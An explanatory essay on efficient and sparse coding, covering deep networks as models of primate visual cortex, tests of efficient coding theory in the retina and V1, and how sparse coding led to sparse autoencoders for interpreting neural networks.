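Even a perfect model can't predict noise. Suppose a neuron's average response varies from image to image with variance σₛ², and each presentation adds noise of variance σₙ². If the experimenter averages n presentations of each image, the largest share of variance that any model can explain is

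$$\text{noise ceiling} = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_n^2/n}$$

With σₛ² = 1 and σₙ² = 4, the ceiling is 50 per cent for four presentations and 80 per cent for sixteen. A model that explains 30 per cent of the variance with four presentations has explained 60 per cent of the explainable variance. Some papers report this share and others report its square root, a correlation, so a score of 0.7 in one paper can be equivalent to 49 per cent in another.

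As with the linear autoencoder, any invertible linear mixing of a layer's units leaves the regression's best prediction unchanged. With a ridge penalty, as with weight decay, rotations of the units still have no effect on the prediction. A high score therefore shows that one can read brain-like responses out of a layer, but not that any single unit behaves like a neuron.

The regression also tests only how well the network predicts the brain, not how well the brain predicts the network. It can give zero weight to units that match nothing in the brain, and a large weight to a signal that the network barely represents. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) separated the effects of training and reweighting in nine object recognition networks. All nine predicted human IT well, but only after both training and reweighting.

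### Recognition accuracy and IT

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) made the best-known case that object recognition shaped IT. They recorded from 168 sites in macaque IT while the monkeys saw 5,760 images of objects from eight categories. The objects varied in position, size and pose, and appeared on unrelated backgrounds.

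Yamins and colleagues then generated thousands of small CNNs. Each had 57 settings for properties such as the number of layers, filter sizes and thresholds. The filter weights were drawn at random from ranges that the settings controlled. For each network, they measured how accurately a linear classifier could use its outputs to categorize the objects, and how well a regression on the same outputs predicted IT responses.

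Among 2,016 networks with random settings, the correlation between accuracy and IT prediction was 0.55. When an automatic search chose settings for high accuracy, the correlation rose to 0.78. The most accurate networks also predicted IT as well as networks from a search that optimised IT prediction directly, even though the search for accuracy used no neural data.

A larger search produced a four-layer network that matched human accuracy on several recognition tasks. Its top layer explained 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below it matched V4 best, explaining 51.7 per cent.

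Yamins and colleagues tested whether IT neurons simply signal an object's category, in which case any good classifier might predict their responses. Predictors given the correct category labels predicted IT better than chance but significantly worse than the network did, and explained almost nothing in V4. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to predict these responses well, and the team concluded that the layered architecture matters too.

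The study shows that, within one family of networks, those that were better at recognition were also better models of IT. It doesn't show that recognition is a better objective than others, because the only other objective it optimised was the fit to IT itself. The search also chose architectures rather than learning individual filters, so it is closer to a model of evolution than of visual experience.

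Cadena and colleagues (2019) found in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* that even in V1, features from a trained classifier predicted responses better than a bank of Gabor filters did. This suggests that V1 computes more than the standard description includes, but models trained on other objectives can also capture this additional computation. *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* trained networks to predict the immediate future of a video from its recent past. These networks predicted V1 responses to natural movies at least as well as supervised classifiers and layered models based on sparseness or slowness did.

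Training has a clearer effect on whether the order of a network's layers matches the order of the visual areas. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks with the same architecture trained on different tasks. For most tasks, the layer that matched V4 was deeper than the layer that matched V1. An untrained network didn't show this order, and neither did networks trained to find edges, solve jigsaws or locate vanishing points.

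### Learning without labels

Infants don't learn to see from a million labelled photographs, so a classifier is an unlikely model of how the ventral stream develops. Contrastive learning needs no labels. It makes two altered versions of each image, for example by cropping it differently, and trains the network to give them similar outputs while keeping the outputs for different images apart. A common form of the loss is

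$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{+}/\tau)}{\exp(s_{+}/\tau) + \sum_k \exp(s_k/\tau)}$$

where s₊ is the similarity between the two versions of one image, sₖ is the similarity to another image k, and τ controls how sharply the loss depends on these similarities. Take τ = 0.1 and 255 other images, each with a similarity of 0.1. If the two versions have a similarity of 0.9, the loss is 0.08. If their similarity is only 0.5, it is 1.7.

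This is close to the slowness objective, with image alterations in place of the passage of time. The other images prevent the network from giving every input the same output, as the unit-variance constraint does in slow feature analysis. Some related methods don't compare different images with one another. For example, VICReg, described in *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, relies instead on the variance and covariance of the outputs, much as slow feature analysis does.

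Zhuang, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised neural network models of the ventral visual stream*, found that contrastive networks predicted responses in several ventral areas at least as well as the best supervised networks. Other unsupervised objectives did worse, including autoencoding and PredNet's prediction of the next video frame. A plausible reason is that reconstructing an image requires a network to keep details of lighting and position but doesn't reward it for separating them from the object's identity. If so, the sparse coding objective used to explain V1 would need an addition to explain IT.

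Contrastive learning also worked on more realistic input. Zhuang and colleagues obtained brain-like representations from noisy, limited recordings of what real children see.

*A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* (Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) found that contrastive networks matched the human ventral stream about as well as category-supervised ones. No tested network captured how the front of the stream distinguishes similar inanimate objects. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports that contrastive networks develop units selective for categories such as faces. These units predicted responses in the brain's face-selective regions better than a network trained only on faces. A region's selectivity for faces is therefore weak evidence that it developed under an objective specific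 to faces.

### Many objectives, similar scores

Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, compared how well 224 networks predicted fMRI responses from human visual cortex. They chose sets of networks that differed in one property while others stayed the same. CNNs and transformers predicted the responses almost equally well. There was also little difference between networks trained by contrastive learning and networks trained to match images with text. The choice of training images had the largest and most consistent effect.

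This doesn't contradict the poor results for autoencoders. Contrastive learning and matching images with text both require a network to tell images apart by their content, so the objectives compared already had a lot in common. The range of successful objectives still seems wide. According to *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (2024), networks trained to estimate spatial properties of a scene, rather than name its objects, also become similar to the ventral stream.

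Conwell and colleagues found that many networks predicted brain responses well even though their internal representations clearly differed. They suspected that the usual methods of linking networks to brains are too flexible to distinguish between these networks.

Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) reported in *High-level visual representations in the human brain* that these representations align with large language models. *Monkey See, Model Knew* made the same kind of comparison in four people and six macaques that had seen the same 1,000 captioned photographs, and found that models trained only on language predicted visual cortex in a similar pattern in both species. Because macaques have no language, the human result can't by itself show that language shaped visual cortex. Visual cortex may simply represent much of the same picture content that captions describe.

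Another possibility is that the shape of a representation matters more than the objective that produced it. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024) measured effective dimensionality, which for principal components with variances λᵢ is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Effective dimensionality is 100 for 100 components with equal variance, but only about 34 for 1,000 components that follow the 1/n curve Stringer and colleagues fitted to mouse V1. Elmoznino and Bonner found that networks with higher effective dimensionality tended to predict monkey and human visual cortex better. However, *Large scale benchmarking of diverse artificial vision models*, an earlier version of the study by Conwell and colleagues, found that neither effective dimensionality nor the number of parameters reliably predicted a network's score.

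Chen and Bonner (2025, *Universal dimensions of visual representation*) looked for dimensions that recur across networks with different architectures, tasks and training images. The recurring dimensions were also the most similar to human visual cortex. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of them had little effect on its similarity to the brain. This is good evidence that much of the match comes from what the objectives share rather than from any one objective.

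The two studies scored networks differently, so the figure of ten does not necessarily conflict with the benefit of high dimensionality. Chen and Bonner used representational similarity, which measures whether images that evoke similar activity in the network also do so in the brain. This score depends mostly on the few dimensions with the most variance, whereas a regression can amplify dimensions with little variance. *Representation Biases* warns that variance is not always a good guide to importance. Networks can represent some features much more strongly than others that they also compute, which could bias comparisons with the brain.

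The scoring method may also affect which objective appears to predict responses best. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) summarises two recent comparisons. Tang and colleagues (2025) used linear prediction and found that a single objective, predicting how the world changes, gave high scores across cortical areas. Sartzetaki and colleagues (2024) used representational similarity and found that training on semantic tasks was key in higher regions.

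### When accuracy and prediction part ways

The correlation that Yamins and colleagues found did not last as classifiers improved, as Linsley and colleagues (2023) reported in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) makes the argument more generally.

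Comparing published networks can mislead, because newer ones differ from older ones in many ways at once. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, avoided this by training over 600 networks themselves, varying the architecture, the number of parameters and the number of images. They scored each one on recordings from macaque V1, V2, V4 and IT, and on whether it confused the same objects as primates did. If C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations, the fitted curves are

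$$S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}, \qquad S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

These curves give the following scores, where 1 is the best possible:

| Operations in training | Neural score | Behaviour score |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10²¹ | 0.45 | 0.54 |

The neural score levels off at 0.48, while the behaviour score keeps rising. Gokce and Schrimpf caution that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested. The plateau is milder than the decline Linsley and colleagues reported, but in both cases, making networks better at recognition eventually stopped making them better models of the brain.

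The plateau also didn't depend on labels. Networks trained with two self-supervised methods, SimCLR and DINO, reached about the same alignment as supervised ones. The objective mainly affected how quickly a transformer reached the plateau, which took far more training steps with labels than without. CNNs had fairly high neural scores even before training, so part of any CNN's score comes from its architecture.

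Gokce and Schrimpf found, as Conwell and colleagues did, that the training images affected how well networks predicted brain responses. Networks trained on photographs of places predicted responses less well than comparable networks trained on general photographs, and training on handwritten digits had hardly any effect on prediction. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that extra computation helps most when it is used mainly to train on more images rather than to add parameters.

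Researchers at EPFL have since extended the project to more kinds of brain recording. Increasing the data, network size or computation again gave diminishing returns, and training directly on neural responses brought only small gains.

### Efficient coding in a deep network

The networks that best predict responses in higher visual cortex typically learn from huge numbers of images by sending error signals backwards through every layer. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) tested whether a version of efficient coding could learn useful higher-level features from far less data, without labels or error signals.

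The network has eleven layers, each of which applies nine fixed filters to every channel. Eight are oriented wavelets, which resemble Gabor functions, and the ninth blurs. Each wavelet produces two outputs, a and b, a quarter of a cycle apart, and the network keeps only √(a² + b²), the square root of the energy model's sum of squares. The network therefore has units like complex cells built in.

The only learned part of each layer is a matrix that mixes the channels at each position. To set this matrix, Passi and colleagues averaged each channel's activity over the image, calculated the covariance of these averages across images, and kept the principal components with the most variance. They trained one layer at a time. The first layer turns three colour channels into 27. The second layer's filters expand these to 243, and PCA reduces them to 64.

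PCA failed to produce local, oriented filters when Olshausen and Field applied it to pixels. Here the wavelets supply those filters, and PCA only sets the weights for combining their outputs. The step that discards phase is also essential, because without a nonlinear step between them, the eleven layers would be equivalent to a single linear transformation of the image.

PCA's objective is to preserve variance, and it does not reward sparse activity. Passi and colleagues chose PCA partly because of a proposal that central brain areas should devote most resources to the most variable features, and partly because it has a unique solution.

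They trained the network on 10,000 photographs and tested whether people could recognise what its final channels responded to. For each of the 50 channels with the most variance, they collected the images that activated it most strongly and most weakly. Participants saw 24 images from one extreme and chose which of two further sets, one from each extreme, matched them, so guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

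| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PCA in every layer, 10,000 images | 87% |
| Untrained | 68% |
| PCA in the last layer only | 60% |
| Classifier trained on the full ImageNet set | 96% |

The low score for PCA in the last layer alone shows that the result also depends on learning in the earlier layers. Participants responded faster to channels with more variance. The test measures whether the images that drive a channel look alike to people, not whether the brain uses that feature. It also left out the other 206 channels in the final layer, which have less variance and may be harder to recognise.

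Passi and colleagues then used the networks to predict fMRI responses in the ventral streams of eight people. With PCA on 1,000 images, the network predicted the responses much better than an untrained one. Adding supervised training on the same images further improved the later layers' predictions. This hybrid network also clearly outperformed a network with the same architecture that received only supervised training on those images. With 10,000 images, the hybrid and supervised networks predicted the responses about equally well.

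The advantage is therefore in learning from little data, and it appeared against a weak baseline. With 1,000 images, the classifier saw one example of each of 1,000 categories, so it had little chance to learn what the members of a category have in common. Also, only the network training used so few images. The regressions that linked the networks to the brain used about 9,000 more photographs per person, along with the brain's responses to them.

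PCA seems to provide a good foundation for the early layers. Adding labels made little difference to how well the first five layers predicted brain responses. When Passi and colleagues froze those layers after PCA and trained the rest to classify images, accuracy dropped only slightly, but it dropped a lot when they froze them at random weights. Shuffling the numbers within each principal component removed the advantage in learning to classify, so that advantage came from the directions PCA had found and not just from the range of weight values.

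All the networks in these comparisons had the same wavelets, so the improvement over the untrained network must come from the learned mixing. But the experiments can't show that variance is the best objective for learning it. Passi and colleagues suggest trying ICA or a sparse method instead of variance. Contrastive learning on the same 1,000 images would be another useful comparison, since it also needs no labels and already rivals supervised training when data are plentiful.

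## Can an efficient coding explanation be shown to be wrong?

An efficient coding explanation combines an objective with assumptions about the constraints, the noise, the permitted encoders and the stimulus ensemble. If researchers fix all of these in advance, they can calculate the optimal receptive field and may find that it doesn't match recordings. But almost any receptive field is optimal under some set of choices, so researchers who choose after seeing the recordings can nearly always find a set that fits. They could even define the objective as similarity to the measured receptive field. Nobody does that, but more reasonable choices also give researchers a lot of freedom to fit the data.

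Park and Pillow (2026), in *Bayesian efficient coding*, give an example with three ways to encode a stimulus that has two independent dimensions. Before the neurons respond, the uncertainty about each dimension has a standard deviation of 10. The encoders reduce it by different amounts:

| Encoder | Remaining standard deviations | Product | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 10 | **10** | 11 | 101 |
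| B | 2 and 7 | 14 | **9** | 53 |
| C | 5 and 5 | 25 | 10 | **50** |

Maximising information means minimising the product, so it favours encoder A, which reveals nothing about the second dimension. Minimising the total absolute error favours B, and minimising the total squared error favours C. A biologist who found any of the three in an animal could call it optimal. Price and Gavornik (2022) complain in *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System* that researchers use the same terms for different things, which adds to the problem.

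The choice of objective matters even for Laughlin's fly, the classic success of the theory. Suppose the fly needs to minimise the average of its error raised to some power p. With small, constant noise, the slope of the best response curve is

$$g'(c) \propto P(c)^{1/(1+p)}$$

Setting p = 2 gives the cube root for squared error, and as p approaches zero the curve approaches Laughlin's information-maximising curve. Park and Pillow reanalysed his data and found that p = ½ explains the response better than information maximisation. At a contrast one-eighth as probable as the most common one, the p = ½ curve has a quarter of its maximum slope, which puts it between the information-maximising and squared-error curves.

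So a rival can fit the data better than even a textbook efficient coding explanation. But this rival has an adjustable exponent, which makes it easier to fit, and there is no obvious reason why minimising the square root of its errors would benefit a fly. The result is stronger evidence against information maximisation than for this particular alternative.

### Should vision favour the most variable signals?

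Two opposite prescriptions are both called efficient coding. Whitening weakens the signals that vary most, whereas Hermundstad, Briguglio and colleagues (2014) argue in *Variance predicts salience in central sensory processing* that central visual processing should be most sensitive to the features that vary most.

Their model has a set of channels, each carrying a signal with standard deviation s. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 enters each channel before the gain L and again after it, and the total output power is limited. The gain that transmits the most information is given by

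$$L^2 = \frac{\sqrt{s^4 + 4s^2/\Lambda} - s^2 - 2}{2(1+s^2)}$$

or is zero if this expression is negative. The number Λ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when output power is scarcer. For two values of Λ, the formula gives:

| Signal s | Gain, Λ = 0.5 | Gain, Λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.06 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 1.37 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

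In the right-hand column, the gain rises with the signal until signal and input noise are equal, then falls. *Efficient processing of natural scenes in visual cortex* explains why. Amplifying a signal helps it stand out from noise that enters later, but it also amplifies noise already in the input. When input noise dominates, the limited output is better used for signals strong enough to be reliable.

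The retinal theory makes the same switch in dim light, so the reversal is a legitimate consequence of the objective. But it is hard to know which regime a system is in before looking at its responses. This is easier in the retina, because the randomness of photon counts follows from the light level.

Hermundstad and colleagues tested their prediction with textures. They whitened photographs of the Botswana savannah, converted patches to equal numbers of black and white pixels, and measured nine statistics of the patterns visible through a 2 × 2 window. Four describe pairs of pixels, four describe triples, and one describes all four pixels. The four-pixel statistic is high when the window usually contains an even number of black pixels. The statistics for horizontal and vertical pairs varied most from patch to patch, followed by those for diagonal pairs, all four pixels, and triples.

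Four people then did a search task in which they saw an image for 120 milliseconds and had to say which of four positions contained a strip of artificial texture in random noise, or a strip of noise in a texture. Higher sensitivity to a statistic meant they could detect it at a weaker level. The more a statistic varied in photographs, the more sensitive they were to it.

Hermundstad and colleagues scaled the nine standard deviations and the nine sensitivities to the same units, then compared them using a measure that equals 1 for perfect proportionality. They got between 0.987 and 0.999. Because all the numbers are positive, even randomly swapping the labels gave about 0.8 on average, but the actual match was still far better than chance. The way the statistics vary together in photographs also predicted which combinations people detected most easily, and much of that prediction needed no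 scaling.

They neither measured the noise independently nor fitted it. They argue that a viewer can judge a texture only from a limited area, and that small samples give noisy estimates. This is plausible, but they don't know how large an area the brain uses. If sensitivity had fallen as variability increased, a theorist could have explained it with the whitening regime. The model also only loosely constrains the size of the effect. In one limit, sensitivity grows with the square root of the standard deviation, while at other noise levels the relationship is closer to the proportional one in the data.

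The experiment did rule out a simpler account, in which people are ideal observers limited only by the size of the sample. Such an observer would be equally sensitive to all nine statistics, but people's sensitivities differed severalfold. Later studies were also riskier for the theory, because the direction of its prediction was already fixed. *Efficient coding of natural scene statistics predicts discrimination thresholds for grayscale textures* extended the test beyond black-and-white patterns, and *Rat sensitivity to multipoint statistics is predicted by efficient coding* extended it to another species.

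The regime can also depend on what counts as noise. Virgili and Marre suggest counting every feature of the scene that is irrelevant to the animal's task. They cite a study of motion detection in flies in which the best detector took a very different form once noise included all variation not caused by global motion. By this definition, even daylight vision can be noisy. The definition may well be right, but it means a theorist has to identify the task before predicting the code.

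### Turning free choices into parameters

Chalk, Marre and Tkačik (2018) placed efficient, predictive and sparse coding in a single family. The objective is to maximize the information that responses carry about the stimulus at a chosen time, given a limit on the total information they can carry. One parameter sets whether that time is in the past or the future, and another sets the limit. These parameters and the stimuli can then affect how sparse the responses should be and whether they should decorrelate the input.

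The best signal to encode can depend on whether the objective is to describe the present or predict the future. Suppose a neuron can encode only one of two signals. Signal A has a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.1 with its own value one step later. Signal B has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. To describe the present, the neuron should encode A, which accounts for 4 of the 5 units of variance. To predict the next step, it should encode B, which accounts for 0.81 units of the variance at that step, compared with 0.04 for A. Someone who didn't know that the objective was prediction might conclude that the neuron was wasting its capacity on the weaker signal.

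Within the framework, measurements could partly resolve the disagreement between theories. An experimenter could estimate a cell's noise and capacity, infer from some of its responses how far ahead it predicts, and test the result on other responses. Virgili and Marre report that some retinal cell types encode the future of certain moving stimuli optimally while others do not. A single setting therefore probably won't suit the whole retina. Choosing a new one for every cell type would bring back the original problem unless independent evidence supported the choice.

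Młynarski and colleagues (2021) address a different problem, which is that no real system is likely to sit exactly at an optimum. They treat optimality as a matter of degree. If U(θ) measures how well a system with parameters θ performs, they assign each setting a prior probability

$$P(\theta\,|\,\beta) \propto e^{\beta U(\theta)}$$

With β = 0, all parameter settings are equally likely, however well they perform. As β grows, probability concentrates around the best settings. Estimating β from measured parameters shows how strongly the system is biased towards good performance. If the estimate is indistinguishable from zero, the objective does not explain the measured parameters. This is a useful test, but it applies only to the specific objective chosen, including the stimuli and constraints used to define U.

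### When the objective barely prefers the observed filters

An objective can also have the right optimum even though other solutions score almost as well. Eichhorn and colleagues measured how much redundancy oriented filters remove from photographs. They whitened 7 × 7 patches and then rotated the outputs, either at random or with ICA, which produces oriented filters like those of simple cells.

For greyscale patches, random whitening removed 3.13 bits of redundancy per dimension, and ICA removed only 0.08 bits more. Over a whole patch, whitening removed about 150 bits and ICA about 4 more. ICA's relative gain over whitening was 2.4 per cent for greyscale images and 3.2 per cent for colour.

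They also fitted the whitened patches with a distribution that depends only on a patch's distance from the origin, which is roughly its overall contrast. This distribution has two adjustable parameters, and rotating the data doesn't change it, so the fit doesn't depend on the filters' shapes. It still described greyscale photographs better than ICA did, improving on random whitening by 0.29 bits per dimension, while ICA improved on it by 0.09. Much of the structure that remains after whitening can therefore be modelled without oriented filters.

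ICA did worse than PCA on a third measure. When Eichhorn and colleagues rounded the outputs to a limited precision, ICA needed up to 1 bit more per dimension than PCA for the same reconstruction error. PCA's directions are at right angles, which keeps the rounding errors small in the reconstructed image. If the objective were accurate reconstruction from a limited number of bits, the best linear filters tested would be PCA's, which V1 doesn't have.

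In the framework of Młynarski and colleagues, redundancy reduction is a nearly flat objective. If ICA's total reduction counts as a performance of 1, a random whitening filter scores 0.976. Making ICA's oriented filters 20 times as probable as that one alternative would take a β (the strength of the preference for higher performance) of about 125. If the alternative scored 0.5, a β of 6 would be enough. Random rotations also vastly outnumber oriented solutions. Other pressures, such as a need for short connections, could easily outweigh a benefit of 2 or 3 per cent.

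This weakens the claim that V1 has oriented filters *because* they reduce redundancy. It doesn't make the match between ICA and simple cells a coincidence, since ICA still selects oriented filters from all possible rotations. A learning rule can follow a consistent advantage even when the final benefit is small. The statistics of photographs might therefore explain how the filters develop without explaining what they are good for.

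Defenders of the theory can reply that the percentage depends on the starting point, and that the retina may already have removed much of the pairwise redundancy before V1 receives the signal. Lewicki and Olshausen reported gains of 15 to 20 per cent on images they had already filtered, which left less pairwise redundancy for comparison. Defenders can also reply that a few bits matter a great deal if they carry the edges and textures we use to recognise things. Eichhorn and colleagues considered this second reply, but patches generated from the ICA model looked no more natural to them than patches generated with random filters.

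Another reply is that V1 is nonlinear and can have more units than the image has pixels. Eichhorn and colleagues agree that better models may reveal a larger advantage for oriented filters. In preliminary work, they combined these filters with divisive normalisation, which divides each unit's response by a measure of overall activity. The combination gained about 10 per cent, but normalisation alone did only 2 per cent worse, so orientation contributed little, at least in that model.

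### What makes a test severe

A test is severe if a wrong explanation would probably fail it. Measuring the noise and other constraints beforehand makes a test more severe, because the theorist cannot then choose the regime that fits. The prediction should also concern something that was not used to build the model. For example, a surround is weak evidence for a whitening theory if the theorist chose the constraints to produce one. Predicting how much the surround flattens the spectrum is a more severe test, and the marmoset recordings did not support that prediction.

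A test of an efficient coding explanation is more informative when a rival objective predicts a different result. Filter shapes often don't distinguish between objectives. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* trained a linear network, a sparse autoencoder and a sparse coding network on the same photographs, and all three learned Gabor-like filters. But the sparse coding units responded more selectively to orientation because they compete with one another. Some monkey V1 cells also seem more selective than a single linear filter with a threshold could be. Measuring selectivity can therefore distinguish models whose filters look alike.

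Changing an animal's environment is an even stronger test. In rats, for example, scrambled movies reduced the number of complex cells. But the test only works if the theory predicts a definite outcome, and sparse coding did not definitely predict how sparseness would change during development.

### Sky and ground in the mouse retina

Gupta, Młynarski and colleagues (2023), in *Panoramic visual statistics shape retina-wide organization of receptive fields*, compared environments within a single eye. A mouse sees bright sky above the horizon and darker ground below it. If the noise is the same everywhere, the signal-to-noise ratio is higher for the sky. The reasoning that predicts weaker surrounds in dim light then also predicts that cells receiving light from the sky have stronger surrounds and smaller centres than cells receiving light from the ground. Cells whose receptive fields straddle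 the horizon should have lopsided surrounds, stronger in the upper half.

To derive these predictions, Gupta and colleagues added noise to photographs of the mouse's natural surroundings. They searched for the filter that gave the smallest average response, keeping its overall strength fixed and penalising weights far from its centre. They then mapped 31,135 receptive fields in 11 isolated retinas, using a fluorescent indicator of the cells' activity.

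The receptive fields followed all three predictions. They changed with elevation but hardly at all with horizontal position, and the trends appeared in each of the ten functional groups of cells. In the six retinas whose orientation the researchers could establish, the lopsided surrounds formed a streak that lined up with the horizon. About 10,000 receptive fields recorded from the axons of ganglion cells in awake mice showed similar trends. In these recordings, the lopsided surrounds covered much more of the visual field, and Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the gradual change in brightness above the horizon.

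This is a more demanding test than matching one average receptive field, because the photographs determined where the differences should appear and in which direction. However, the three predictions aren't independent, since they all follow from one gradient in signal-to-noise ratio. Gupta and colleagues assumed that the noise was constant and did not measure it across the retina. The filter's shape also depends on their penalty on distant weights. Without it, the best filter is an oriented Gabor. Because related efficient coding theories make similar predictions, the data don't show which objective is right.

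The distribution of light-sensitive pigments could partly explain the result instead. The part of the mouse retina that receives light from the sky is more sensitive to ultraviolet light, which the experiments on isolated retinas relied on. Cells there may have received a stronger signal, which could have strengthened their surrounds, as brighter light does. The recordings from awake mice suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, because other light-sensitive pathways were working normally. Forest-dwelling mice would be a good further test. Brightness changes less with elevation in dense forest, so their receptive fields should be more uniform if the efficient coding explanation is right.

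### Barlow's revision

Barlow himself revised the hypothesis. V1 has far more neurons than the optic nerve has fibres, so it has no obvious need to compress its input. Eichhorn and colleagues report that by 2001 Barlow preferred the term "redundancy exploitation" to "redundancy reduction", to avoid implying that the aim was compression. On this view, the brain benefits from knowing the regularities in its input, whether or not it removes them from its signals.

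Changing the hypothesis from reducing redundancy to exploiting it was a concession, and the new version fits the cortex better. But it is also harder to refute, since almost any useful response exploits some regularity. Even the correlated firing of parasol cells is compatible with it, because the brain could use that redundancy later.

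## How did sparse coding become a tool for interpreting neural networks?

Sparse coding is also useful outside brain research. Engineers use it to represent signals compactly, and AI researchers use it to break a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can understand. The objective has stayed much the same, but the inputs and the method of finding the code have changed.

### Choosing elements from a dictionary

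*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, traces today's methods back to signal processing as well as neuroscience. Engineers often chose a dictionary in advance and looked for a few elements that added up to a given signal. Matching pursuit (Mallat and Zhang, 1993) picks the element that best matches the signal, subtracts its contribution and repeats on the remainder. Basis pursuit (Chen and colleagues, 1998) adjusts all the coefficients together, minimising the sum of their absolute values while reproducing the signal exactly.

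Matching pursuit and basis pursuit can give different codes for the same signal. Take the earlier two-pixel dictionary of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and the signal (1, 0.5). Matching pursuit starts with the third element, which is the best match, and gives it a coefficient of 1.06. This leaves a remainder of (0.25, −0.25), which takes both of the other elements to represent. Basis pursuit uses only two elements, with coefficients of 0.5 for the first and 0.71 for the third. The absolute values of its coefficients sum to 1.21, compared with 1.56 for matching pursuit.

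Olshausen and Field's algorithm also learned the dictionary, but it had to compute the coefficients iteratively for every image patch. Lee and colleagues published faster algorithms in 2006. These still solved an optimisation problem for each input, which takes a lot of computation when there are billions of inputs.

### Replacing the inner loop with an encoder

One solution is to train a network to predict the result of the optimisation. Gregor and LeCun did this in 2010 with a network that refines its estimate over a fixed number of steps. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which Andrew Ng described in lecture notes in 2011, uses only one step. It has a single hidden layer and learns to reconstruct its input while keeping most of its hidden units, called latents, at zero.

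Sparse coding finds the coefficients a for an input x by solving

$$a(x) = \arg\min_a \; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\lVert x - \sum_i a_i \varphi_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

An SAE computes them directly, and then reconstructs the input:

$$a(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat x = W_d\, a(x) + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The rows of W_e are the latents' filters, and the columns of W_d are the dictionary elements φᵢ. A negative entry in b_e acts as a threshold for one latent, while b_d shifts the origin of the data. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average of

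$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

The loss of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has the same two terms as that of sparse coding, and the dictionary elements usually have a fixed length for the same reason as in 1996. The main difference is that sparse coding searches for the best coefficients for each input, whereas an SAE learns one set of encoder weights for all inputs. Statisticians call this amortised inference. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an SAE as a way to approximately solve the sparse coding problem with a restricted encoder.

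Makhzani and Frey soon proposed a version called the k-sparse autoencoder. It keeps the k largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero, with no penalty on the size of the latents.

### From word vectors to transformers

Researchers also began applying sparse coding to representations that other models had learned, such as word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that summarises how a word is used, based on the words that appear near it. Similar words have similar vectors, but the individual numbers rarely have an obvious meaning.

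*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts since 1989 to find meaningful components in such vectors. Several of these studies used a word intrusion test, in which people see several words that score highly on one component and one that does not, and try to pick out the intruder. Murphy and colleagues (2012) reported precision on the test of 46 per cent for components from a standard matrix factorisation and 92 per cent for sparse, non-negative ones. Faruqui and colleagues (2015) applied sparse coding to several kinds of word vector and raised accuracy from 57 to 71 per cent.

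To explain why this works, Arora and colleagues (2018) argued that the vector for an ambiguous word is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its separate meanings, and that sparse coding can recover those vectors. Yun and colleagues (2021) applied sparse coding to the activations of BERT, a transformer language model in which a word's representation depends on its context, rather than to fixed word vectors. They analyzed all the layers together and found that different meanings of words separated more clearly in later layers.

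### The superposition hypothesis

Elhage and colleagues (2022) gave a reason to expect an overcomplete dictionary inside a network. According to their superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction. An activation vector is then the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

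The directions can't all be at right angles, so features interfere with one another. In the two-pixel dictionary, a strength of 1 on the third feature also registers as 0.71 on each of the other two. High-dimensional spaces can hold a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, so the interference between any two features can be small. Interference also matters less when few features are active at once, as Elhage and colleagues found in small model networks.

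Compressed sensing theory gives the conditions for recovering sparse features from fewer dimensions than there are features. Recovering K active features out of N requires the number of dimensions to exceed some constant multiple of K log(N/K). With 20 active features, K log(N/K) is about 124 if there are 10,000 possible features and 216 if there are a million. A hundredfold increase in possible features thus requires less than twice as many dimensions.

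Superposition would explain why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. But *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham et al., 2024) calls superposition only one hypothesised cause of polysemanticity.

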